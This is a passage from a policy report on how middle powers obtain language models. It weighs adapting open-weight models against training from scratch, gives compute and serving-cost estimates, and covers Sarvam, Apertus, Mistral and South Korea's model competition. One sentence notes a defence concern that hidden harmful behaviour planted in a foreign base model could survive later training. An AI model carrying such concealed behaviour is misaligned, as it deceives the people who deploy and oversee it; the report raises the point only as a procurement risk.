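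Later Japanese models come much closer to closed ones. The Swallow Project (2025) judged that its Llama-based model from March 2025 approached GPT-4o. On a Japanese conversation test in February 2026, the larger GPT-OSS Swallow scored 0.916, slightly above Gemini 3 Pro at 0.906 and GPT-5.1 at 0.897. Qwen3-Next, a Chinese model not adapted to Japanese, also scored 0.916, so this test no longer separates the best models and doesn't show that adaptation was necessary. In May, the project changed the model that grades the answers, partly to catch invented facts and mistakes more accurately.

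Zhang and colleagues found that newer closed models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, had some of the smallest language handicaps of the models tested. They also answered most questions about local culture better in the local language than in English, which weakens the claim that American models understand other cultures only through English. However, the study compares each model's performance in the local language with its own performance in English, so it doesn't show whether GPT-5.4 knows more about Greece than Krikri does. OpenAI has since released stronger models. There seems to be no published comparison of the newest SEA-LION or Swallow models with the closed frontier models of late 2026.

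### Fluency, local knowledge, dialects and norms

Fluency is a much weaker reason than it once was to adapt open models to widely used languages, because closed models and some general open ones already write good Japanese, Korean and Norwegian. The case is stronger for languages such as Burmese, in which even SEA-LION's larger model scores only 31. But there is less evidence that closed models also do badly in Burmese, because SEA-LION's developers improved on a weak open model. A government should test the best closed model in its language before paying for an adaptation.

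Adaptation has a better record on local knowledge, with Typhoon as an exception. Takase and Honda offer an explanation. Among the models they tested, scores on general subjects in Japanese rose with the total amount of training in any language, but scores on Japanese culture rose with the amount of training on Japanese text. The fit was loose, and both relationships were logarithmic, so each further gain requires a multiple of the previous training. If this holds elsewhere, larger English-centred models will keep getting better at mathematics in Greek without learning nearly as much about Greece. But a frontier developer can train on so much text that even a small Greek share might exceed what a Greek laboratory can manage. A ministry can also supply local facts without retraining by putting the relevant documents into a closed model's context, although a high tokenisation premium limits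 how many fit.

The case for adapting open models to dialects is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. The Norwegian questions in Chae and colleagues' study were in Bokmål, one of two official written forms, so the study didn't cover the other form, Nynorsk, or any spoken dialect. *The African Language Tax* left out Nigerian Pidgin because the collection of translated sentences it used has none in that language. A developer can't easily tell whether a model works well for these speakers, so commercial pressure to improve it is probably weak. A public programme could collect recordings and text even if no company would, and with open weights it could train a model on that data without a foreign company's permission.

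A closed model given the right documents can probably handle factual questions about a country's legal and cultural norms, such as which court hears a tenancy dispute. Adapting a model to those norms also involves choices about what it should refuse, how it should address an elderly person and how it should describe a disputed border. Closed providers let customers adjust some of this through instructions, within limits the provider sets, while anyone who holds a model's weights can train in their own choices. This control is an advantage of open models for governments even when a closed model is more fluent and has more knowledge, though an authoritarian government could use it to train in its own version of history.

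## The cost of adapting an open model and of training one from scratch

A national team needs far less computing power to adapt a published model than to train one of the same size from scratch. Its total costs fall by a much smaller share, because it has to pay for staff, data and experiments either way. If many people use the finished model, running it can cost more than training it.

### Estimating the computation

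The standard estimate of the computation needed to train a language model is

C = 6 × N × D,

where C is the number of arithmetic operations, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens of training text. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters.

Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 operations. Continued pretraining of a model of that size on 100 billion tokens, about as many as the Swallow team used to adapt Llama 2 to Japanese, takes 4.2 × 10^22 operations, or 150 times fewer.

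Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour. Training from scratch then takes about 4.4 million chip-hours and costs $8.75 million. The adaptation takes about 29,000 chip-hours and costs $58,000.

### What the formula leaves out

Switzerland's Apertus is almost exactly the model in this example, with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) reports that training took 6.74 × 10^24 operations and about 6 million chip-hours. Each chip therefore performed about 3.1 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a quarter less than the example assumes, and the training would cost $12 million at $2 per chip-hour. That figure excludes failures, downtime and slow early running. The team estimates that, with such overheads included, repeating the training would take 4,096 chips about 90 days. That is 8.8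 million chip-hours, or $17.7 million, twice the formula's answer.

The Swiss engineers had to deal with a faulty chip driver, a bug that crashed whole machines and storage that was too slow. Late in the training they tried a less precise number format, which made training about 26 per cent faster. After about 300 billion tokens the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose sharply, so they went back to the old format. The failed experiment used three times as many tokens as the entire adaptation in the example.

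*Compliant by design*, an article from the Swiss Academy of Engineering Sciences, reports that more than 100 scientists worked on Apertus and that the electricity for training alone cost over a million francs. *Apertus*, a page from the federal technology institute in Lausanne (EPFL), lists the public contribution as more than 10 million chip-hours on the Alps supercomputer, plus money from the board that oversees the federal institutes. The chip-hours also cover research on more specialised models. The partners don't seem to have published a total in francs.

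The formula can be even more misleading for adaptation. In August 2026 the information company Thomson Reuters described how it had adapted Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3.5-397B for lawyers, tax advisers and journalists. Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Thomson*, estimate that the whole development cost about $40 million, including staff, computing, outside experts and vendors, and that the final training run accounted for less than $450,000 of this, or about 1 per cent. Most of the rest went on research, engineering and experiments that the company can reuse for later models.

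The gap in total cost can therefore be much smaller than the 150-fold gap in computation. If staff, data, experiments and post-training (the fine-tuning that follows pretraining) cost $20 million either way, training from scratch in the example costs $28.75 million, only 43 per cent more than the $20.06 million for adapting an open model. In practice, training from scratch usually also needs more people and trial runs, and a small university team can adapt a model for far less than $20 million.

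Neither method gets a middle power close to the frontier. Training Apertus took about a fifteenth of the 10^26 operations that Schwab and colleagues use to identify a frontier developer. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the cost of frontier training at least doubles every year and may grow as much as 3.5-fold. A budget that covers a tenth of a frontier training run today would cover 1.25 per cent of one in three years at the slower rate, and about 0.2 per cent at the faster.

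### When training from scratch overtakes adaptation

An adapted model has a head start, but a new model trained on the same text can eventually overtake it. Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025) measured when this happens in *ATLAS*, as part of a study with 774 training experiments. They trained base models on a trillion tokens in 420 languages, then continued training copies on one language each. They compared the copies' loss on unseen text with that of new models of the same size trained only on that language.

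The adapted models did better at first in all eight languages for which they report a crossover. At 2 billion parameters, the new models overtook them after 144 billion to 283 billion tokens, depending on the language. Longpre and colleagues have no clear explanation for the differences between languages. From models of several sizes, they estimate the computation at the crossover as

C = 1,113,708 × N^1.65.

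Dividing by 6 × N gives the number of tokens, which for 2 billion parameters is about 206 billion, within the measured range. (A figure caption in the paper gives a constant nine times larger, but that would put the crossover at 1.9 trillion tokens and contradict the measurements.)

For a model with 70 billion parameters, the formula gives a crossover of about 2.1 trillion tokens. This is a long extrapolation, since the largest model in the study had 8 billion parameters. But it suggests that a team with 100 billion tokens of Japanese, about a twentieth of the crossover, should adapt an existing 70-billion-parameter model rather than train one from scratch.

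Several things probably push the crossover later in practice. The base models in this comparison had been trained on only about 14 billion tokens of each language other than English, and a modern open-weight model may have been trained on far more. The formula also ignores the effect of repeating text, although few languages have trillions of tokens of text. When Longpre and colleagues had to reuse Hindi and Swahili text many times, the gains from further training shrank. The comparison also covers only how well a model predicts text in one language. A model trained only on Swahili might predict Swahili well but lack the mathematics and programming skills that a general base model learns from English.

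Countries with many languages also need more computing power. According to Longpre and colleagues, serving four times as many languages equally well takes about 2.7 times as many tokens and a model 1.4 times as large. Together these require about 3.8 times the computation. A joint model for four countries would therefore save little computing power compared with four separate ones, though the countries would need only one team of engineers.

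### The cost of running a model

A government that runs its own model pays for the machines whether or not anyone is using them. Its cost per token is

hourly cost of the machines ÷ tokens actually produced in an hour.

The cloud company Vultr gives instructions for running Sarvam 105B, an Indian model, on eight NVIDIA B200 chips. As a made-up example, suppose such a server costs $36 an hour in all and can produce 10,000 tokens a second, or 36 million an hour, while a foreign service charges $3 per million tokens for a model that does the job equally well. The effect of low use doesn't depend on these figures.

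| Share of capacity used | Domestic cost per million tokens |
|---|---|
| 100% | $1.00 |
| 50% | $2.00 |
| 33% | $3.00 |
| 24% | $4.20 |
| 10% | $10.00 |

A 40-hour working week is 24 per cent of all hours, so a server that only civil servants use would cost more than a foreign provider's service even if it ran at full capacity throughout those hours. A large foreign provider avoids this problem by serving customers who work at different hours. A government can partly avoid it by sharing one system between ministries or by running bulk jobs, such as translating old records, at night. A server kept mainly as a fallback will look expensive by this measure because it needs spare capacity.

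Tokenisation premiums affect the comparison too. If a foreign model needs twice as many tokens for the same Hindi letter, its $3 price is effectively $6, and the domestic server breaks even at 17 per cent use instead of 33. Sarvam AI's *Open-Sourcing Sarvam 30B and 105B*, the developer's own account, describes a tokeniser designed for all 22 of India's officially listed languages. The company calculates that its 30-billion-parameter model can produce up to ten times as much Indian-language output per chip as a Qwen3 model, because of this tokeniser and software tuned for the Sarvam model.

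Serving the public takes much more hardware than serving an office. Public AI, which offers Apertus to users worldwide, reports in *With love, from Switzerland* that it set aside over 115,000 chip-hours for September 2025, across 20 clusters in at least five countries. That is about 160 chips running continuously, or $230,000 a month at $2 per chip-hour. Public AI compares this amount to what a city the size of Geneva uses. Switzerland has roughly 45 times Geneva's population, so serving the whole country at that rate would take about 5 million chip-hours a month and would use as much computing power in five or six weeks as the main training run for Apertus.

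Some users have good reasons to pay for their own machines anyway. The Swiss canton of Ticino installed chips in its own data centre to translate confidential documents. EPFL's *Apertus powers in-house AI translation for Ticino* explains that employees who use the online translator DeepL must follow strict data protection rules, and sometimes have to remove personal details by hand first. Their time is a cost of using the foreign service that the bill doesn't include. A locally run model doesn't have to be Swiss, however. The translation software used Mixtral, a French open-weight model, before it switched to Apertus.

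### Sarvam's move to its own pretraining

The Indian company Sarvam has tried both methods. It started in 2024 with Sarvam-1, a model of about 2 billion parameters for ten Indian languages and English. According to *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), a paper on a similar-sized model for Tamil, Sarvam trained Sarvam-1 from scratch on about 4 trillion tokens. In 2025 the company adapted Mistral Small into the larger Sarvam-M. It then went back to training from scratch for Sarvam 30B and Sarvam 105B, which it published in March 2026.

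Both new models are "mixtures of experts", which means that each token passes through only part of the network. N in the formula is therefore the number of parameters that each token uses, about 10 billion for the larger model and 2.4 billion for the smaller. Sarvam trained the larger model on 12 trillion tokens and the smaller on 16 trillion, which took about 7.2 × 10^23 and 2.3 × 10^23 operations. Together that is a seventh of the computation for the large Apertus model, and it would cost about $1.3 million at the prices in the example.

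The Indian government's support was about twenty times that. The Press Information Bureau's *Sarvam AI Powering a Made-in-India AI Revolution* (2026) puts it at ₹246.72 crore in money and computing time, or roughly $27 million. Sarvam also builds speech models, so this figure covers more than the two language models. The support comes from the IndiaAI Mission, whose total budget is ₹10,372 crore (about $1.15 billion), according to Open Source For You's *Sarvam Releases 30B and 105B LLMs Under Apache 2.0* (2026). Some computing time probably went to waste. NVIDIA, which supplied technical help and has an interest in describing the problems it solved, reports that Sarvam's early clusters were unreliable during month-long runs and that chips often waited for slower processors to prepare the text.

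The results are respectable for a small company, but other open models of the same size score higher. *Sarvam 105B and Sarvam 30B* (2026), by the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, gave Sarvam 105B a score of 18 on the firm's combined index, compared with 12 for Sarvam 30B and 8 for Sarvam-M. Sarvam 105B is also newer than Sarvam-M and more than four times as large, so its higher score doesn't show that pretraining works better than adaptation. Comparable open-weight models scored between 22 and 33, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored highest. A team that adapted gpt-oss-120b would have started with almost twice Sarvam 105B's score.

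Sarvam's larger model did better in the company's own tests, scoring 90.6 on MMLU, an exam-style test, against 90.0 for gpt-oss-120b. But in Artificial Analysis's tests, Sarvam 105B completed only 1.5 per cent of a set of difficult computer tasks, while the Chinese GLM-4.5-Air completed 20.5 per cent. Sarvam 105B also tended to guess when it didn't know an answer.

Indian languages are the main reason for the project, and the evidence of how well the model handles them comes from Sarvam itself. The company translated 110 questions into 22 languages, each in both its own script and Latin letters, and had Google's Gemini 3 compare pairs of answers. Sarvam 105B won about 90 per cent of the comparisons. The result is strong, but it doesn't show whether Sarvam could have done as well by adapting gpt-oss-120b with the same data.

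Foreign companies may also do some of this work for free. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes how NVIDIA continued pretraining its open Nemotron 3.5 Super model for Indian languages. Natural text was scarce in many of them, so the company translated English documents to create 2.83 trillion tokens in 22 languages. But translated English text probably contains less about Indian law and customs than text that Indians wrote.

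### Whether repeated adaptation gives practical sovereignty

Chen and colleagues argue that an institution can become largely independent without pretraining a model. It can adapt an open-weight model, then train each new version from the previous one. After a few rounds, they argue, the original developer hardly matters. They describe sovereignty as a spectrum and accept that owning the whole training process would give an institution more of it, but they consider this too expensive for most institutions.

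Their results show that adaptation can greatly change a large model. They retrained all the weights with professional texts, pairs of better and worse answers, and rewards for good research and accurate citations. They also trained the model to follow a publicly written set of principles. The table compares the adapted model with its base model and with Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 4.8.

| Test | Qwen3.5-397B (base) | Thomson-1.0-Large | Claude Opus 4.8 |
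|---|---|---|---|
| Law (average of 10 tests) | 73.3 | 78.4 | 78.3 |
| General abilities (average of 9) | 73.5 | 76.7 | 78.7 |
| of which languages | 77.6 | 78.4 | 83.2 |
| of which coding | 43.9 | 39.9 | 57.4 |
| Political neutrality | 51.5 | 97.3 | 82.8 |
| Overall average (24 tests) | 73.0 | 78.5 | 79.5 |

The overall average overstates how close the model is to the frontier in general, because 13 of the 24 tests are in law, tax and journalism, the fields the company trained it for. About a third of the gain over the base model comes from the jump in political neutrality. A government would probably welcome that change, since a Chinese model's political answers are a common worry. But the score for languages rose by less than a point, so the project is poor evidence that a model can be adapted to Greek or Burmese. The coding score fell slightly.

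The claim about repeated training is weaker, because the published results cover only the first generation of models. Chen and colleagues estimate that this generation made up for as much as seven months of progress by the leading companies. To keep pace, an institution would need a similar gain about every seven months from the same pretrained weights, and nobody knows how long such gains would continue. If Alibaba or Moonshot AI published a much better base model, the institution would have a strong reason to abandon its own models and start again from the new one. Like Ukraine with Gemma, it would still depend on a foreign developer for the next big improvement.

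Chen and colleagues concede that they have no control over the base model's training data, that they still depend on foreign chips, and that later training can't easily change a model's architecture. They also cite early research suggesting that some properties from pretraining may survive later training. They think this matters little, because a developer has no reason to make harmless properties hard to remove. A defence ministry would worry about harmful properties, such as the hidden behaviour that *Against Comparative Advantage* warns about.

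Repeated adaptation gives an institution lasting control over how its model behaves and when it changes, which may be all a tax office needs. But adaptation isn't necessarily cheap. Thomson's $40 million is more than the $27 million of Indian state support for Sarvam, although Sarvam also has private investors and pays Indian wages.

### Why some governments still pay for pretraining

Control over the training data is the best reason to train from scratch, because adapting an existing model can't provide it. The Apertus team excluded websites whose owners had opted out of AI crawling by January 2025, including pages others had collected before the owners opted out. It also removed personal information and designed the data to comply with the EU's AI Act. A team that starts from Qwen inherits the effects of whatever text Alibaba used and can't reliably remove them. The Swiss team also published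 its data pipeline, code and intermediate versions of the model so that researchers can study how it learned.

Pretraining also lets a country give its languages more weight from the start. About 40 per cent of Apertus's pretraining data is in more than 1,800 languages other than English. Its instruction-tuned versions did better than Meta's Llama 3.3 70B at translating between German and the varieties of Romansh, one of Switzerland's national languages. Language is a weaker reason to train from scratch than data control, since teams can also add languages and extend a tokeniser by adapting an existing model.

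Some governments want to have people who can train a model in case foreign companies stop publishing theirs. Sarvam AI makes a similar argument and plans much larger models now that its methods and data are in place. *Against Comparative Advantage* adds that a state-backed laboratory's model could be a common base that domestic companies and security agencies train further on their own private data. The skills are probably worth having, but a government would have to keep paying for new models to maintain them.

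Politics also affects the choice between adapting a model and training one from scratch. The Press Information Bureau presents Sarvam's models as a source of strategic autonomy and economic resilience, and quotes the minister Amit Shah as saying that the company shows why the future belongs to India. Indian critics objected to Sarvam-M's French base, and a better adaptation of another foreign model might not have satisfied them. South Korea's main programme requires training from scratch, so an adapted model would not qualify.

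The decision is easier for a country that already owns the computers. Switzerland bought the 10,752 chips in its Alps supercomputer for research of all kinds, so using them for Apertus mainly left other scientists less time on the machine. SATW notes that Switzerland was lucky to have bought the chips before the United States restricted exports. A country that had to buy a supercomputer first would have to spend much more.

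Even the Swiss, who trained Apertus from scratch, don't plan to do so for every version. Hernández-Cano and colleagues chose a training schedule that let them extend the run from a planned 9 trillion tokens to 15 trillion and allows them to resume pretraining later. EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* describes the next version as an update with better reasoning and the ability to handle images and sound. In it, Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, says that Apertus "is not about competing with frontier models from private companies".

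## Why governments want domestic firms to release open models

The Swiss institutions behind Apertus can give it away because they don't rely on selling models for income. Mistral in France and SK Telecom in South Korea are companies, but they also publish weights that cost them a lot to produce. Their governments welcome these releases, and South Korea makes them a condition of public support. But the firms and the governments have different reasons for favouring open release, and these can conflict once a firm's models are good enough to sell.

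### What a firm behind the leaders gains

Few customers will pay much for the tenth-best closed model, so its developer loses little by releasing the weights. Engineers can then try the model without a contract, build tools around it and check how it behaves. Some of their employers later pay for hosting, retraining or support.

Mistral's page *#1 in Sovereign AI* advertises open-weight models "you own and control", alongside paid products for customising them and building applications. Customers can run the models on their own machines or rent Mistral's cloud. The page displays the logos of BMW, HSBC and the European Space Agency, among others.

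Suppose a firm would earn a yearly profit R by selling access to its model as a closed service. If it publishes the weights, rival hosts take a share s of that profit. The firm also earns an extra profit G from people who discover it through the open model and buy other services. Publishing pays if

G > s × R.

With made-up figures of R = €20 million, s = 0.5 and G = €30 million, the firm gives up €10 million by publishing and gains €30 million. If its model improves until R reaches €200 million, publishing costs €100 million. A better model would probably raise G as well, but G would have to more than triple for the firm to break even.

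A firm that releases an open model can use the licence to restrict how other companies host it. Moonshot AI lets people download Kimi K3, but a hosting business that makes more than $20 million a year has to negotiate a separate agreement to serve it, according to *Korea's Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment* (Kan, Wang and Patel, 2026).

Some firms also release open models to increase sales of their other products. Kan and colleagues cite an old rule of technology strategy, "commoditize your complements", which holds that when one product gets cheaper, demand rises for whatever people use with it. Google gives away its Chrome browser because more web use brings more search advertising. Nvidia supports open models because it wants to sell chips to more than a handful of large American companies. SK Telecom belongs to a group that makes memory chips and is building data centres, so the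 group could profit from wider use of AI even if SK Telecom's model earned nothing.

### What the state gains

A government also cares about the other domestic firms that might use the model. If a Korean maker of hospital software builds on SK Telecom's weights for free, the country benefits even though SK Telecom earns nothing. When South Korea's science ministry chose its first five teams in August 2025, it gave high marks to proposals that let other companies use the models commercially, according to Asia Business Daily's *High Scores for In-House Model Development and Open Source Policies*.

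Open release also gives the public a return on subsidised computing. In Inven Global's *LG AI Tops Korea's Sovereign AI Project* (2026), a translated briefing, officials describe the state's chips as a limited national resource and open-source results as what participants contribute back. The public keeps the released models even if the company fails or a foreign firm buys it, as Google bought DeepMind.

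Prestige is another motive. After the second round of the competition, the vice minister, Ryu Je-myung, said the results strengthened South Korea's position as one of the world's three leading AI powers. But the international index he relied on also ranks closed models, so prestige is a better reason to have a national model than to publish it.

A government can encourage open release through its purchases as well as its grants. The Centre for Future Generations' *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy* proposes steering some of the EU's roughly €2 trillion of yearly public procurement towards European open-weight developers. It also proposes giving applicants with open projects preference for public computing time. The centre opposes a general requirement to buy open models, because closed ones will often be better and many smaller firms see compulsory openness as a threat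 to their business.

### France and Mistral

Former researchers from Google DeepMind and Meta founded Mistral in Paris in 2023. Bpifrance, the French state investment bank, owns shares in it, and in its first year Mistral used computing time on Leonardo, a European public supercomputer in Italy. In February 2025 Emmanuel Macron told television viewers to download Mistral's chat app instead of ChatGPT. FrenchWeb's *MISTRAL veut peser dans l'industrie de l'IA* (2026) describes the company as Macron's standard-bearer for French innovation.

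Mistral has never published everything it makes. The table shows some of its main models.

| Model | Launch | Release |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | September 2023 | Open weights, permissive licence |
| Mixtral 8x7B | December 2023 | Open weights, permissive licence |
| Mistral Large | February 2024 | Closed |
| Mistral Large 2 | July 2024 | Open weights, commercial use only by agreement |
| Mistral Medium 3 | May 2025 | Closed |
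| Mistral Large 3 | December 2025 | Open weights, permissive licence |
| Mistral Large 4 | October 2026 | Open weights, 23 days after launch |

Mistral withheld the weights of its best model when the company was closest to the frontier. In February 2024 it presented Mistral Large as second only to OpenAI's GPT-4 among models sold through an API. It returned to permissive licences for its largest models after it had fallen behind. The Centre for Future Generations estimates that Mistral's models are six to twelve months behind the leading American and Chinese ones and cost more per token.

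The inequality predicts this, since R was high in early 2024 and much lower once customers could download good Chinese models for free. But Mistral is only one firm, and it may have had other reasons, such as wanting to stand out from American competitors.

The June 2026 cut-off gave Mistral a new selling point. According to Nolan (2026, *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*), the model has about a trillion parameters, and Mistral is pitching it to businesses that worry about losing access to closed AI. Mistral launched the model on 6 October (Deutscher, 2026, *Mistral launches open-source Mistral Large 4, details AI roadmap*) and released its weights on 29 October (Dotson, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for Mistral Large 4*).

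### The 2023 negotiations over the EU's AI Act

In autumn 2023, as the EU's institutions negotiated the final text of the AI Act, the European Parliament wanted binding duties for developers of foundation models (large general-purpose models). In November France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper opposing these duties. Reuters reported that the three governments preferred "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", without penalties at first. They argued that the risks lay in how people applied AI, not in the technology itself.

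Mistral's role is partly documented. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, argued publicly that month that the law should regulate products rather than the underlying models. Cédric O, France's digital minister until 2022 and by then a Mistral adviser and shareholder, campaigned against strict rules for models. Both men sat on the generative AI committee that the French government set up in September 2023.

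The claim that Mistral changed the government's position is an inference. The company had access to the government and an interest in the outcome, and the joint paper resembled its argument. But the three countries' economy ministers had already met in Rome in October to coordinate their industrial policy on AI, and American companies were also lobbying for lighter rules. Macron also seems to have believed the argument. Days after the negotiators reached a deal in December, he warned that Europe would end up regulating things it no longer produced or invented.

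The joint paper would have helped developers of closed models as much as developers of open ones. One beneficiary would have been Germany's national champion, Aleph Alpha, which sold closed models at the time. Less than three months after the deal, Mistral launched Mistral Large as a closed model and announced a partnership with Microsoft, which invested €15 million. Some members of the European Parliament complained that talk of protecting European champions had benefited a large American company.

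The episode is therefore good evidence that France wanted to protect a domestic developer, but weak evidence that it wanted open weights. The final law does, however, ease some duties for open models. Mistral has since become more comfortable with the rules. Özcan and colleagues cite a report that the company committed to the Act's voluntary code of practice.

### South Korea's competition

South Korea is a better test, because its government required open release before it knew which firms would win. In June 2025, the science ministry invited applications for an "independent AI foundation model" project. Teams had to aim for at least 95 per cent of the performance of the world's best recent models, and the results would be open source, according to AI Matters' *South Korea Launches Ambitious Project to Build Homegrown AI Model Rivaling ChatGPT*. The state offered chips, data and help with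 hiring foreign researchers. Kan and colleagues put the total budget at about $350 million.

| Stage | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | August 2025 | Naver Cloud, LG AI Research, SK Telecom, NC AI and Upstage chosen from 15 consortia |
| First evaluation | January 2026 | NC AI and Naver Cloud out |
| Extra call | February 2026 | Motif Technologies joins |
| Second evaluation | August 2026 | Motif out |
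| Third evaluation | Due February 2027 | Two finalists from LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage |

In both completed evaluations, benchmarks counted for 40 points, expert reviews for 35 and user tests for 25.

### The dispute over Chinese components

Naver Cloud scored well enough to pass the first evaluation. But its model's encoders, the separate networks that turn images and sound into numbers a language model can process, used unchanged weights from Alibaba's Qwen. The ministry disqualified the team on 15 January 2026.

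Digital Today reports that the original notice defined an independent model as a domestic one whose developer carries out "everything from model design to pre-training". The ministry ruled that a team could use open-source designs but had to reset the weights and do the training itself. Naver replied that it had its own encoders and that the borrowed ones played a small part. Officials refused to consider this explanation because it arrived after the evaluation had begun, according to Asia Business Daily's *Fate Determined by Originality Criteria* (2026).

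Accounts differ on how clear the rule was. Kan and colleagues write that the government settled the rule only after the teams had submitted their models. The ministry says its guidelines included examples and that Naver never asked about the rule. The ministry promised more detailed rules for the next round, including scores that vary with how much of the training was independent.

Other teams faced similar complaints. In early January the head of another Korean AI company accused Upstage of deriving its model from one by China's Z.AI, then apologised after Upstage showed its training records. The official reviewers criticised how Upstage and SK Telecom had credited earlier work, but treated this as an ethical shortcoming and let both teams advance.

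The ruling is hard to justify as protection against a foreign supplier cutting off access, because Naver already holds the encoder weights and Ryu accepted that there was no licensing problem. Digital Today's *From scratch debate shakes Korea's sovereign AI foundation model project* reports that Lee Kyung-jeon, a professor at Kyung Hee University, argued that the right to modify and run a model matters more than where its parts come from. Lee Seong-yeob of Korea University thought the decision was predictable, because the government wants to use these models in core national infrastructure. Hidden flaws in a foreign component would be a reasonable concern in such infrastructure.

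The ruling makes more sense if the government's main aim is to have Korean firms that know how to train models. Officials said teams should not be "free-riding on someone else's training experience". The project also asks the teams to publish their own weights so that other companies can build on them. These demands are compatible as industrial policy, since the ministry wants a few firms to learn training, the hardest part, and many others to use the resulting models.

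### Motif's elimination and the new frontier programme

Motif had the best model in the second round by outside measures. Its model scored 47 on Artificial Analysis's index, compared with 37 for Upstage, 35 for SK Telecom and 31 for LG, according to *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination* (Lee Gyu-lee, 2026). The company has fewer than 30 employees and spent about $15 million on computing for the model, including experiments. Kan and colleagues called the model the best non-Chinese open model in the world at the start of September.

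The ministry eliminated Motif anyway because it scored lower on usability and practical application. Lee Gyu-lee (2026) reports in *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* that the best and worst teams were only 4 points apart on benchmarks, 2.4 in the expert review and 5 in the user tests. Motif objected, but the ministry dismissed the objection on 11 September.

Kan and colleagues heard that reviewers also feared foreign investors might take Motif's technology abroad. They find this fear puzzling because the competition requires teams to publish their technology. Their objection holds for the published weights, but a foreign owner could also get Motif's staff and its next model. Korean firms can still use the model Motif published in July, so the state still gets some benefit from a team it has dropped.

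The three remaining teams are each getting about 1,000 Nvidia B200 chips for the second half of 2026. Renting all the chips costs about 120 billion won (roughly $89 million), according to Ahn Se-jun's report for iNews24 (2026).

The government has lost confidence in the original plan. Nam (2026), in *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*, describes how it reviewed in September whether to hold the third evaluation at all. It decided to continue, but now aims only to approach the open-weight models in worldwide use. It also plans a separate programme for frontier models from early 2027, with 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) of public money. Lee Gyu-lee (2026), in *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*, quotes Lee Seong-yeob, who doubts that companies or ministries would choose the national model if a Korean frontier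 model existed.

### Canada and the United Arab Emirates

Canada backs Cohere, a firm that shares much less. Cohere published the weights of Command R+ in 2024 and Command A in 2025 under licences that bar commercial use without a separate agreement. Researchers can test these models, but a company that wants to build on them has to pay. The Canadian government nevertheless committed up to C$240 million in December 2024 to help Cohere get more computing power. Canada gets a domestic supplier and some research benefit, but other Canadian companies can reuse little of Cohere's work for free.

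In the United Arab Emirates, the state funds open models directly. The Technology Innovation Institute, a government research centre in Abu Dhabi, published Falcon 40B in May 2023. Its licence initially required businesses that earned more than $1 million with the model to pay a 10 per cent royalty, but the institute soon dropped this and adopted Apache 2.0. A government laboratory can give up royalties because it doesn't depend on revenue from the model. A few months later, the institute restricted hosting in the licence of a larger model, Falcon 180B, so even a state-funded developer may want to keep some commercial control.

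### Whether openness serves the country or the firm

France and Canada support their national developers whether or not those firms release their best models openly. Macron promoted Mistral's chat application while the company was keeping some of its strongest models closed, and Canada did not make its funding conditional on a permissive licence. In both countries, the firm's commercial position seems to explain its releases better than the government's wishes do. The South Korean government made its own choice about openness by setting a condition, and the Emirati government did so by running the laboratory.

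Open release might still serve the national interest by spreading AI through the economy, but the evidence is thin. According to AAP's *SK Telecom Unveils A.X K1, Korea's First 500B-Scale Hyperscale AI Model*, SK Telecom's consortium said that more than 20 institutions had signed letters of intent to use and test A.X K1, but those it named were SK Telecom affiliates and foundations linked to the group. Ryu credited the company with large-scale commercial use, and Upstage plans to bring its model to the public through the web portal Daum. A firm could do all of this with a closed model. The number of unrelated Korean companies building products on the weights would be a better measure, but nobody seems to have published it.

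Naver's later work may provide another test. In September a Naver-led consortium of 32 companies and institutions won a state contract to build cybersecurity models, with up to 256 Nvidia chips over ten months, The Korea Times (2026) reports. The consortium plans to release the models as open source to strengthen the Korean security industry, according to Financial News' *NAVER Cloud Begins Developing Two 700B-Class Cybersecurity-Specialized AI Models* (2026).

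There is more evidence on revenue, but it doesn't isolate the effect of openness. Mistral announced in *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier* that it had raised €3 billion at a valuation of more than €21 billion. Investors evidently expect the strategy to be profitable, but Mistral also sells closed models, cloud computing and engineering work. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* finds that Mistral's role in sovereign cloud projects has kept growing. Government projects that build on its weights include Denmark's Danish Foundation Models and Bulgaria's BgGPT, so other countries have also benefited from France's national champion.

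If a national champion catches up with the frontier, its government will have to choose between the firm's profits and free use of the model by everyone else. Mistral closed its best model in 2024, and Alibaba has now done the same with Qwen4-Max. South Korea may face this choice soon. Ryu told Lee Na-yeon of ZDNet Korea (2026) that the state would invest its 4.7 trillion won as equity and seek matching private money. As shareholders, the government and private investors would earn more if the model stayed closed and sold well. The ministry doesn't appear to have said whether firms in the frontier programme must publish their weights. It would be easiest to require this in the call for applicants, before any of the firms has a frontier model to protect. The ministry planned to issue the call once the National Assembly approved the budget in December.

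## Limited capacity to regulate releases

South Korea's science ministry can require firms that take its grants to release their models openly, because the firms want the money. No middle power has similar leverage over Alibaba or Meta, whose models many other countries build on. So some governments may leave open-weight models unrestricted because they couldn't enforce a restriction. A shortage of expert staff contributes to the problem, but a lack of legal authority seems to matter more. Some governments could do more but have chosen not to.

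### What a release restriction requires

To stop developers from publishing models that could help someone make a biological weapon, a government needs a legal definition with a threshold that separates the few dangerous models from thousands of harmless ones. Legislators often base this threshold on the amount of computation used in training, because a developer can estimate it before anyone has tested the model.

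A fixed compute threshold goes out of date, however, as training methods improve. If the computation needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months, as *Against Comparative Advantage* estimates, matching a model that takes 10^26 operations today will, after t months, take

C = 10^26 × 2^(−t/8).

This falls to 10^25 after about 27 months. A government then has to either lower its threshold, which would also cover more harmless models, or let some dangerous models through.

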